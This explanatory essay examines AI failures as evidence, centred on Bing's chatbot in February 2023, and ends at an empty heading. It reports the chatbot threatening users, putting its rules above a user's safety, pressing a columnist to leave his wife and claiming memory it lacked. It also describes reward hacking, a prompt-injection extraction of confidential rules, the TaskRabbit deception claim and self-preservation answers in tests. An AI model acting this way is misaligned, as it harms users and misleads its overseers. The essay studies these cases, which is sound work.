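# Real-world AI failures as evidence of unintended behaviour, from Bing's chatbot to social media feeds

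## What is unintended behaviour, and what can one failure prove?

Unintended behaviour in an AI system is behaviour that the people who built or deployed the system did not want, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, within days of its release. Social media feeds, in which software chooses and orders the posts for each user, have promoted content that users say they do not want. People on several sides of the debate about AI risk cite such cases as evidence, often too quickly. Much the same failure can come from a badly chosen goal, a hurried launch or a user trying to provoke it.

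A specification is everything designers use to tell a system what to do: its objective, data, instructions and limits. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in a similarly broad sense, covering both the training environment and the reward. A proxy is a measurable quantity, such as clicks, that designers use in place of what they care about. Deployment means using a system with real people or real systems, as opposed to training or testing it.

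### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a large neural network. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (its weights) until the output scores well on some measure. Nobody writes out the chatbot's replies or a set of rules that determines them. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) compares the training process to training a dog.

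In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter out duplicates and some harmful material, and train the network to predict what comes next. OpenAI gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text in any style found in its data, whether courteous or abusive. The training objective favours likely continuations, whether or not they are true. At this stage, designers influence the model's behaviour almost entirely through their choice of text.

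Fine-tuning narrows the range of the model's behaviour. People write good answers to sample questions, or take them from existing models, and developers train the network to imitate them. These examples, and the guidelines that the writers and reviewers follow, now express what the developers want. The guidelines have gaps, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it could not predict every input, so it outlined a few categories for its reviewers and relied on the model to generalise from their feedback.

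The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers to prompts and people rate or compare them. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. Each update makes the original model more likely to give high-scoring answers and less likely to give low-scoring ones. The scores stand for what the designers want, and a company normally combines several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules, and whether users like the answer. Developers have to decide how much each one counts, and their choice affects how the model behaves.

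Last, the operator, the company that offers the chatbot, builds the model into a product. It may add filters, web search and other tools, and it usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's conversation. The system prompt is ordinary text and does not change the model's weights. It works only as far as training has made the model responsive to such text, so an operator can rewrite it quickly but cannot be sure that the model will follow it. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to restrain a faulty update. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

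Some developers also publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so a rule against helping to build bombs outranks a user's request to do so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target and gives four reasons why the company's models depart from it. Training may lag behind a revision of the text, or may accidentally teach something contrary to it. No training covers every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on.

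### Five sources of failure

Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the literal objective but defeats its purpose, and reward hacking when it does so by exploiting a training or test signal. The flaw was in the reward, which was only a proxy for stacking, and not in the learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm makes such a flaw more dangerous because it can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Human ratings are also a proxy. When people judged a simulated hand through a camera, it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping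 the object.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent (here, a program that learns to act in a game) that had to reach a coin. During training the coin lay at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward in training, so the agent got no feedback on which was the goal. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels made the error less common. Language models make similar mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues showed a large model called Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums with exactly two unknown values, which the model was supposed to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values,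 it replied "What's 6?"

AI systems often fail simply because they lack competence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Researchers can distinguish incompetence from a wrongly learned objective by checking whether the system still acts skilfully when it fails. The 2022 paper on Gopher includes a game in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past every obstacle and kept following the partner even as its losses grew.

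*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) puts a related distinction into numbers. A researcher gives a model the same task many times and splits its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can be split into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to scatter. Steady pursuit of a wrong objective shows up as bias, while failures that resemble industrial accidents show up as variance. This split is useful, but bias alone doesn't show that a model has an objective, because a model that has learned a false date will also repeat it every time without pursuing a goal.

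The fourth source is misuse by a person, such as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The system does what its user asks, against the developer's wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects public reports of AI systems that seem to pursue hidden aims, excludes conduct that a user drew out by adversarial prompting. That rule is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it doesn't absolve the developer of responsibility, since the developer can expect some users to try this.

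The fifth source, careless release, lies with the organisation. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT after letting good results from a small trial outweigh the doubts of some expert testers, who had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update also shows how sources can combine. It added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a proxy that can favour agreeable answers. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Changing any one of the reward signal, the checks or the launch decision might have spared users the flattery, so it is not very useful to ask which was the real cause.

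Misalignment, the most common word in these arguments, means that a system pursues or favours something other than what its designers or users want. It is not a sixth source, and researchers disagree about whether it requires the system to have goals. In the 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model whenever its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires it. In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" only for harm that a system causes knowingly, but they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias.

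Some philosophers use "misalignment" to mean something much stronger than unintended behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that the usual definitions share little beyond the idea of goals or behaviours that people did not intend or want. It also describes a stronger sense, "rapid swamping", in which a system values some goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned in the weaker sense, but an argument from that flattery to rapid swamping needs a further premise.

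### Three questions about one event

In arguments about AI failures, people often merge three questions: whether the system did what was reported, why it did it, and what that implies about other systems. Each question needs its own evidence.

It can even be unclear whether a behaviour came from the model or from the people testing it. According to a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not. OpenAI has not released the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lie depended on prompting.

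Investigators can be certain that an AI system took an action and still not know why. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents and separately rated their confidence that an AI system had acted and their confidence in the explanation. They sorted the incidents into 16 groups, and had high confidence that an AI system had acted in 13 of them but high confidence in the explanation in only one. The gap is wide, although these are two scholars' judgements about a sample that depends on what organisations chose to disclose. In one of their cases, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that its models had reached real systems during security exercises. It attributed this mainly to faulty test arrangements, partly because the models' written reasoning stated that they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that this reasoning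 was biased towards seeing the situation as a simulation, which weakened its explanation but did not change its account of which models had acted.

Generalising from one failure to other systems is the hardest step, because a single event shows only that something can happen. Summerfield and colleagues compare today's anecdotes about AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan and seemed to have invented a phrase. Nobody had estimated how often she would produce such a fitting pair of signs by chance. Enthusiasm for the research collapsed after the Columbia psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

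### The evidential test

Terrace was asking, in effect, how likely the striking observation would be if the exciting hypothesis were false. The general rule is that a failure supports a hypothesis only so far as the failure is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, and by Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability:

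odds after the failure = odds before the failure × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an observer gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that current training methods cannot reliably give a chatbot the manners its designers want. A new chatbot then insults a user in its first week. The observer gives this a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, since a rushed launch and a few determined users could well produce an insult even with sound methods. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, to about 0.64. The probability of the hypothesis is now 0.64 / 1.64, or about 0.39, which makes the insult real but weak evidence.

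A failure that sound methods would rarely produce does far more. The table starts from 0.30 in every row.

| Observation (invented numbers) | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult in the first week | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Insults that persist after two rounds of retraining against them | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.81 |
| A freak reply in garbled symbols | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.30 |
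| No insult in the first week | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Persistent insults raise the estimate because they are more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The garbled reply is rarer still, but it doesn't change the estimate because it is equally improbable either way. The quiet week is easy to overlook, but if insults count in favour of the hypothesis, their absence has to count against it. With these numbers, the absence shifts the estimate further than the insults do.

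People mostly learn of failures from reports, so the relevant probability is that of hearing about one. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 700 bad conversations a week, enough for regular news stories under either hypothesis. The ratio for "someone, somewhere, got an alarming reply" is therefore close to 1, and further articles about the same reply do not increase it.

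An event's likelihood ratio also depends on the hypothesis being tested. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is close to conclusive evidence that the company's release checks could miss flattery, because a flattering model passed them. But it is weak evidence that ChatGPT had aims of its own, since a reward signal that favours agreeable answers would lead to flattery with or without such aims.

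## What did Bing's chatbot do in February 2023?

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and ten days later the company limited each conversation to five questions. In between, the chatbot scolded a user who was right about the date, told a student that its rules mattered more than not harming him, and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Most of the evidence is transcripts and screenshots that users chose to publish. Some are much better attested than others, and what the user had typed first also matters.

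### A complaint in November 2022

The first known complaint appeared on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote about a chatbot called Sydney. The journalist Steve Mollman (2023) recounts in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. Gupta warned that he might report it, and the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". When he spoke of sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt". In another reply from the thread, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the chatbot describes itself as "perfect and superior" and refuses all feedback.

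Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment when asked. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives. The best argument that the thread is genuine is its date. Few people outside Microsoft and its test users could have known the name Sydney in November 2022, and a forger would have had to anticipate the style of the February transcripts almost three months early. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

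### The launch and the argument about the date

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a preview in February 2023 and called it a "copilot for the web" (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot used a model from OpenAI and could search the web and summarise what it found. Microsoft admitted testers from a waiting list and at first set no limit on conversation length.

The first problems to surface were factual errors. Dmitri Brereton checked the examples in Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon. It gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the correct figure was $2.00. Willison (2023) collected these errors and the first hostile transcripts in *Bing* on 15 February. He later withdrew one criticism because a vacuum cleaner thought to be cordless also came in a corded version.

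In the best-known of the early transcripts, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked the chatbot where *Avatar* was showing that day, and specified the new film, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and would appear on 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user pointed out the contradiction, and the chatbot then said that the date was 12 February 2022 and the film was ten months away. When the user mentioned that a phone also showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus.

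The user's messages were blunt at times ("you are wrong trust me on this one") but never abusive. The chatbot's replies grew steadily more hostile. In reply to the eighth user message that Willison quotes, it complained that the user was wasting its time. When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, it called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". Near the end, it wrote the line that people repeated most: "You have not been a good user." It then told the user to apologise, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude", and the page displayed buttons for the first two options.

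The evidence for this exchange is screenshots from a pseudonymous account. Willison at first thought it looked like a prank, but decided it was probably real because it resembled other examples appearing at the time and the account had the comment history of an ordinary Reddit user. These are reasonable grounds but not proof. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had told testers to change their attitude, which may be a secondhand account of the same episode.

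Another Reddit user, yaosio, posted a quieter exchange in which the user asked whether the chatbot could remember their previous conversation. It said it could, then produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out and asked how it felt about being unable to remember, it replied with a long run of near-identical sentences about being sad and scared. After the user explained that it was designed this way, it asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" The emotional reply came in answer to a question about feelings, so the clearer unprompted error was the chatbot's false claim to remember earlier conversations, which is easy to overlook beside that reply. This transcript too survives as screenshots, which Willison accepted with the same reservation.

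### The reply to Marvin von Hagen

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had already obtained the chatbot's confidential rules by prompt injection when he asked for its opinion of him. Prompt injection means typing text designed to make a model ignore its operator's instructions. Von Hagen claimed to be a developer at OpenAI and asked the chatbot to print "the full Sydney document". It printed a long list of rules, including one against revealing the name Sydney and one that called the rules "confidential and permanent". Other people extracted almost the same text by different methods, so the chatbot probably did not invent it for von Hagen, but all the copies could be incomplete.

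Von Hagen posted about the rules on Twitter. Later he gave the chatbot his name and asked what it knew about him and for its honest opinion of him. The chatbot searched the web for his name, found his posts and described him as a "potential threat to my integrity and safety". When he asked which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him, it wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

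Willison took the headline of his article from a line the chatbot wrote shortly afterwards, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The full sentence sounds less menacing. It makes a second exception for requests for harmful content, in which case the chatbot said it would add a disclaimer, summarise the search results harmlessly, or perform a similar but harmless task. The safety section of the leaked rules lists these responses in nearly the same words. The only concrete threat in the reply was to report von Hagen to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

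Von Hagen had asked the chatbot to choose between its rules and his safety, and he had given it a reason to describe him as an attacker, which it could find on the web. But he had not asked it to put its rules first, and Microsoft is very unlikely to have wanted that answer. The evidence is von Hagen's own record of the exchange. The reply's match with the leaked rules is consistent with it being genuine, though von Hagen also had those rules.

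### Kevin Roose's two hours

On the evening of Tuesday 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of people testing the limits of what it would say. His newspaper published the whole transcript of about 10,000 words that Thursday, including every message Roose had typed, which makes this the best-documented of the exchanges.

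Those messages explain much of the darker half of the transcript. Roose asked about a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the parts of themselves that people suppress. Pirate Wires stresses in a sceptical account that the chatbot first answered that it had no persona or ego and was "just a chat mode". Roose pressed it to imagine a shadow self anyway, and it wrote that it wanted to be free, independent, powerful, creative and alive. He then asked what such a self might hypothetically do. Fox News listed the chatbot's answers under a headline about nuclear codes and a deadly virus. Because Roose had invited it to make up dark fantasies, those answers are weak evidence of what it would have written unasked.

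The chatbot's declaration of love is harder to attribute to Roose's prompting. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he wrote that it came "out of nowhere". That may be an overstatement, since he had been drawing personal confessions out of the chatbot for some time and admitted trying to push it out of its comfort zone. But he had not asked for romance. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) reproduces a passage of his column in which he says he told the chatbot he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to the subject of love for much of the next hour. It told him that he was not happily married and should leave his wife.

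At one point Roose asked for help buying a rake. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, the chatbot gave a sensible, detailed list of things to consider, then went back to writing that it wanted to love him and be loved. It could still do the job it was built for, but changing the topic did not end the behaviour.

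NPR's story also covers Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press. The chatbot complained to him about news coverage of its mistakes, called him ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. His account is stronger evidence than an anonymous screenshot because he is a named reporter describing his own experience. However, the story leaves out his side of the conversation, so readers cannot judge how far he provoked the insults.

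### Microsoft's response and the limits on conversation

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spoke to Roose the day after the conversation. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, quotes him as saying he was glad the discussion was "happening out in the open" and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott also said Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations.

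Microsoft published its first general account, *The new Bing & Edge*, a little over a week after the launch. Much of it concerned search. Microsoft reported that users liked the citations but that the chatbot handled live sports scores badly, and it planned to give the model four times as much source material for factual questions such as those about financial reports. In a short passage on the hostile replies, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into answers outside "our designed tone". The company blamed confusion in long sessions and a tendency to mirror the user's tone, and added that most users would never run into the problem.

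The threshold of 15 questions does not fit every case. Bing's reply to von Hagen opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation, so it was probably the first reply of that session. The argument about *Avatar* became hostile at the eighth message quoted, although Willison reproduced only highlights and the full conversation may have been longer.

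Microsoft's main remedy was to limit the length of conversations. In a post that OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates to 17 February, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that the model no longer received it. The chatbot also began to decline questions about Sydney or its feelings with a stock sentence about preferring not to continue the conversation.

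Many users disliked the cap, and Microsoft began to loosen it within a week, first raising it to six turns (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). More increases followed through March (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023; Digital Trends, 2023; Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports the last two increases.

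| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (launch) | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Within the next week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

As Microsoft raised the limit on session length, it added a counter that showed users how many turns they had left and let them choose between precise, balanced and creative answers. By June, sessions could run to twice the length at which the company had first found problems. Microsoft evidently believed by then that it could control the chatbot's tone in other ways. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, had credited "steady progress" by the engineers when he announced the 8 March increase.

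### What Microsoft knew before the launch

Microsoft had tested the chatbot before its public launch. At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, said that Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly assembled a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, to examine the new model. After the scandal broke, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He said his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual concerns of responsible AI, and that the hostile conversations were "a genuine surprise".

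Gupta's thread contradicts Parakhin, at least if Parakhin was describing everything that users had reported. Semafor also found that early testers had reported problems. Parakhin may still have been describing accurately what reached his own team. Ben Schmidt, the information designer who drew attention to the thread in February, observed that the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on. If so, the warning reached Microsoft's support staff but not Parakhin's team. That would also be a failure, but a different one from knowing about the behaviour and launching anyway.

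It is also unclear how much the trials could have taught Microsoft about the chatbot it launched. A company spokesperson said the Indian tests had begun with "earlier models", and Parakhin described gradual changes from one of Microsoft's own models to the best OpenAI had produced. A year without complaints about the early versions would therefore be weak evidence that the last one would behave well.

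In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* summarises the warning: inaccurate and strange responses might take time to reduce. Microsoft went ahead. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* adds, from the same report, that Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. The warning about "strange" responses is too broad to show that anyone at OpenAI expected threats or declarations of love, but it weakens the idea that only a public release could have revealed that something was wrong.

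Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most advanced models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, which summarises a Microsoft document from October 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, later reported that Microsoft ran the Indian trial of GPT-4 without this board's approval, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his own board of directors. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, drawing on a New Yorker investigation, gives a similar account, in which OpenAI had advised against the test and the director Tasha McCauley learned of it informally after a board meeting.

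Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the trial in India had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had. That reversal and two separate journalistic investigations are fairly good evidence that the trial lacked the joint board's approval. Whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an earlier model is still unsettled. If it was GPT-4, a review before the trial would have covered the system that told him he was doomed.

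### How much of the chatbot's use went wrong

Most people who tried the new Bing had no such experience. In a post after the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings on its AI-powered answers were favourable, from testers in more than 169 countries. The figure covers only people who rated answers, and a thumbs-down could mean anything from a wrong sports score to a threat. The post also presents the ratings as feedback on search answers, so they are weak evidence about long conversations.

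Mehdi told NPR that the disturbing cases were "literally a handful of examples" among testers who by then numbered a million. He was counting the cases that had come to light, and Microsoft's posts don't include a count of hostile replies. The company reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If questions and replies each count as messages, 50 messages are about 25 turns, so at least 1% of conversations, and probably more, reached the troublesome length of 15 questions. If each of the million testers had one conversation, about 10,000 conversations would have had 50 or more messages, though most of those may have been pleasant.

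Mehdi said that Microsoft did not regret the release, because lab testing can reveal only so much. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged in the same NPR story that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of conversation may lose to a faster competitor. But he thought it "very clear" that Microsoft had not released the product responsibly, given how many people would be using it.

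The reported harm was distress. Roose said he could not sleep after his conversation, and O'Brien was deeply unsettled even though he knew the chatbot could not think or feel. None of the accounts describes a physical injury. The chatbot had little means of causing one directly because it could only search the web and write text; according to its leaked rules, "its action is limited to the chat box".

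## Why did Bing's chatbot behave as it did?

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published a full technical account of why Bing's chatbot turned hostile or how they trained the model behind it. Outsiders have relied on a short passage in a Microsoft blog post, an executive's tweets, the leaked rules and the transcripts. The main explanations concern the length and tone of the conversations, missing training, the size of the model, its web searches, and the character it was playing. Several could be true at once, but none explains all of the transcripts.

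### Long conversations and borrowed tone

In its post on the chatbot's first week, Microsoft attributed the behaviour to long sessions and to the model mirroring the user's tone. In long sessions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. Microsoft thought the mirroring took "a lot of prompting" to bring about.

Mikhail Parakhin, whose team ran the chatbot, gave a more specific explanation on Twitter. A chatbot's model receives the whole conversation as a single text, with tags that mark who wrote each part. Parakhin wrote that in long conversations, a tagging problem left the model confused about who had said what, so it could start predicting the user's next message instead of writing a reply. If the user had sent several rude messages, the most likely next message was another rude one. He added that most sessions had only one to three turns, and that his team had only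 recently noticed the drift in longer ones.

This explanation fits the dispute over the *Avatar* film fairly well. The hostility grew turn by turn, and each hostile reply became part of the text that the model was continuing. But the user was never abusive, so the chatbot had little hostility to copy. Kevin Roose was trying to change the subject when the chatbot kept declaring its love, so it wasn't copying his tone either. The reply in which the chatbot ranked its rules above Marvin von Hagen's safety came so early that the length of the session can hardly have been the cause.

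Microsoft's cap of five turns per conversation is a poor test of whether long conversations caused the hostile replies, because the chatbot began to refuse questions about Sydney and its feelings at about the same time. A drop in hostile replies would therefore fit almost any explanation.

### Missing training

ChatGPT had been public for ten weeks when the new Bing launched, and it rarely behaved like this unless users worked to trick it. Soon after the first Bing transcripts appeared, an essay in Communications of the ACM raised the question of why the two chatbots behaved so differently. They seemed to be closely related systems built on OpenAI's technology, and ChatGPT's training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings.

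Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed a hypothesis in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a collection of screenshots with a short commentary. Branwen argued that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. Examples of good conversations give a model little practice at recovering from bad ones. Once a conversation no longer resembles the examples, one odd reply makes another more likely. RLHF scores the model's own replies, so it can penalise the odd ones.

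Branwen's evidence was circumstantial. The chatbot often produced long runs of near-identical sentences, which are common in base models and which human raters dislike. At the launch, Microsoft's Sarah Bird had described the preparations in some detail, mentioning fine-tuning but not training on human ratings (RLHF). Her team had the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing, then used it to label the results under guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists. Branwen also doubted that Microsoft could have rebuilt OpenAI's rating system in the time available. On 1 March Parakhin tweeted that the new choice of chat styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which Branwen took to suggest that RLHF was a recent addition. The tweet is just as consistent with Microsoft having used some RLHF from the start.

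Microsoft later confirmed part of the hypothesis. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had used "an early version" of GPT-4, as quoted in GeekWire and Fortune (2023). In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about an unreleased version of GPT-4 that had not had more training, which gives some support to another part of the hypothesis. Branwen also treated the absence of RLHF as confirmed, but the evidence does not establish this. Mehdi did not mention RLHF, and "more training" could mean more of a kind the model had already had.

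The hypothesis still explains well why Bing differed from ChatGPT. It explains less well why Bing was more likely to produce threats and declarations of love than harmless rambling. Branwen suspected that the cause was the dialogues Microsoft used for fine-tuning, perhaps including material from its older chatbots, but outsiders have not seen them.

### The size of the model

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures of this kind are harder to remove from larger models. As evidence, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 study he co-wrote. The study used a language model to write test questions, then tested models of different sizes on them.

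Branwen pointed to the study's results for models without RLHF. The larger ones, with 22 and 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights), gave answers that favoured their own preservation about 60% of the time, while the smaller ones stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The difference is modest, and giving such answers to test questions is much less extreme than threatening a student.

A commenter who had studied the paper closely objected that it showed larger models to be more self-preserving when answering as an "Assistant" character, not in general. Careful prompting or fine-tuning, the commenter argued, might use a large model's abilities without that character. Branwen replied that Bing's chatbot was supposed to be an assistant, so the finding applied to it. He has a point, but the exchange shifts much of the explanation from the model's size to the character it plays.

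This conjecture is also in some tension with the RLHF hypothesis. The commenter summarised the 2022 study as finding that the troubling answers became more common with more RLHF as well as with greater size. If that held for Bing, extra RLHF would not obviously have helped. Another participant pointed out that the study had found large models to be sycophantic, whereas Bing's chatbot was notorious for telling users they were wrong. Microsoft also kept GPT-4 in Bing while relaxing the session limit, which suggests that the hostility was manageable in a model of that size.

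### Reading about itself

When Bing's chatbot searched the web, the results became part of the text that the model was continuing. If a user asked about the chatbot, or about someone who had written about it, those results could include its leaked rules and reports of its worst replies. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time.

Von Hagen's exchange is the clearest example, since the chatbot found his posts about its rules before it called him a threat. Hubinger's collection includes similar cases. One user reported that the chatbot started calling them its enemy when they pointed out that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Another reported that the chatbot worked out the source of a passage it was asked to translate, although the user had tried to remove the clue. Hubinger could not be certain every example was real, but he thought their shared quirks, such as the repetition, would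 be hard for a person to fake.

Branwen described a feedback loop in which strange replies led to news stories, searches brought those stories back to the model, and the model produced more strange replies. He warned that Bing had begun to retrieve his comments, so anyone testing his ideas on the chatbot after 16 February might instead be measuring its ability to read what he had written.

This explains why the chatbot treated particular people as enemies. It doesn't explain Deepa Gupta's thread from November 2022, when there was almost nothing about Sydney on the web, or an argument about cinema times. Even in von Hagen's case, the search results explain why the model mentioned his hack but don't obviously explain why it threatened him over it.

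### The character in the text

A persona is the consistent character that a language model presents in conversation. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum quarrel, a model has to infer what kind of person is speaking, and its pretraining text includes a vast range of speakers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) summarise a general version of this idea, which Anthropic researchers call the persona selection model. According to this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them.

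On this view, the text given to Bing's model made a resentful machine the most likely character for it to play. The leaked instructions described a chatbot with a secret name and permanent, confidential rules. Users then accused it of being wrong, tried to extract the rules, or asked about its hidden self. Science fiction has many machines in that position, and most of them are unhappy. Parakhin disputed that the leaked text was the real prompt and suggested that the real one would contain sample exchanges, so the instructions may have shaped the character in ways that outsiders cannot see.

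The persona account explains the content of the replies, which the other accounts leave out. Threats, jealousy and pleas for freedom are all familiar from fiction. It also explains why the chatbot could give Roose sensible advice on buying a rake and then go back to professing its love, since an infatuated character can still answer a practical question. But the account can be made to fit nearly any behaviour. If the chatbot had always been polite, people could have attributed that to a polite persona. A fairer test is whether the account predicts something that nobody had yet observed, for example that training a model in one bad habit would give it others typical of the same sort of character.

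### Emergent misalignment

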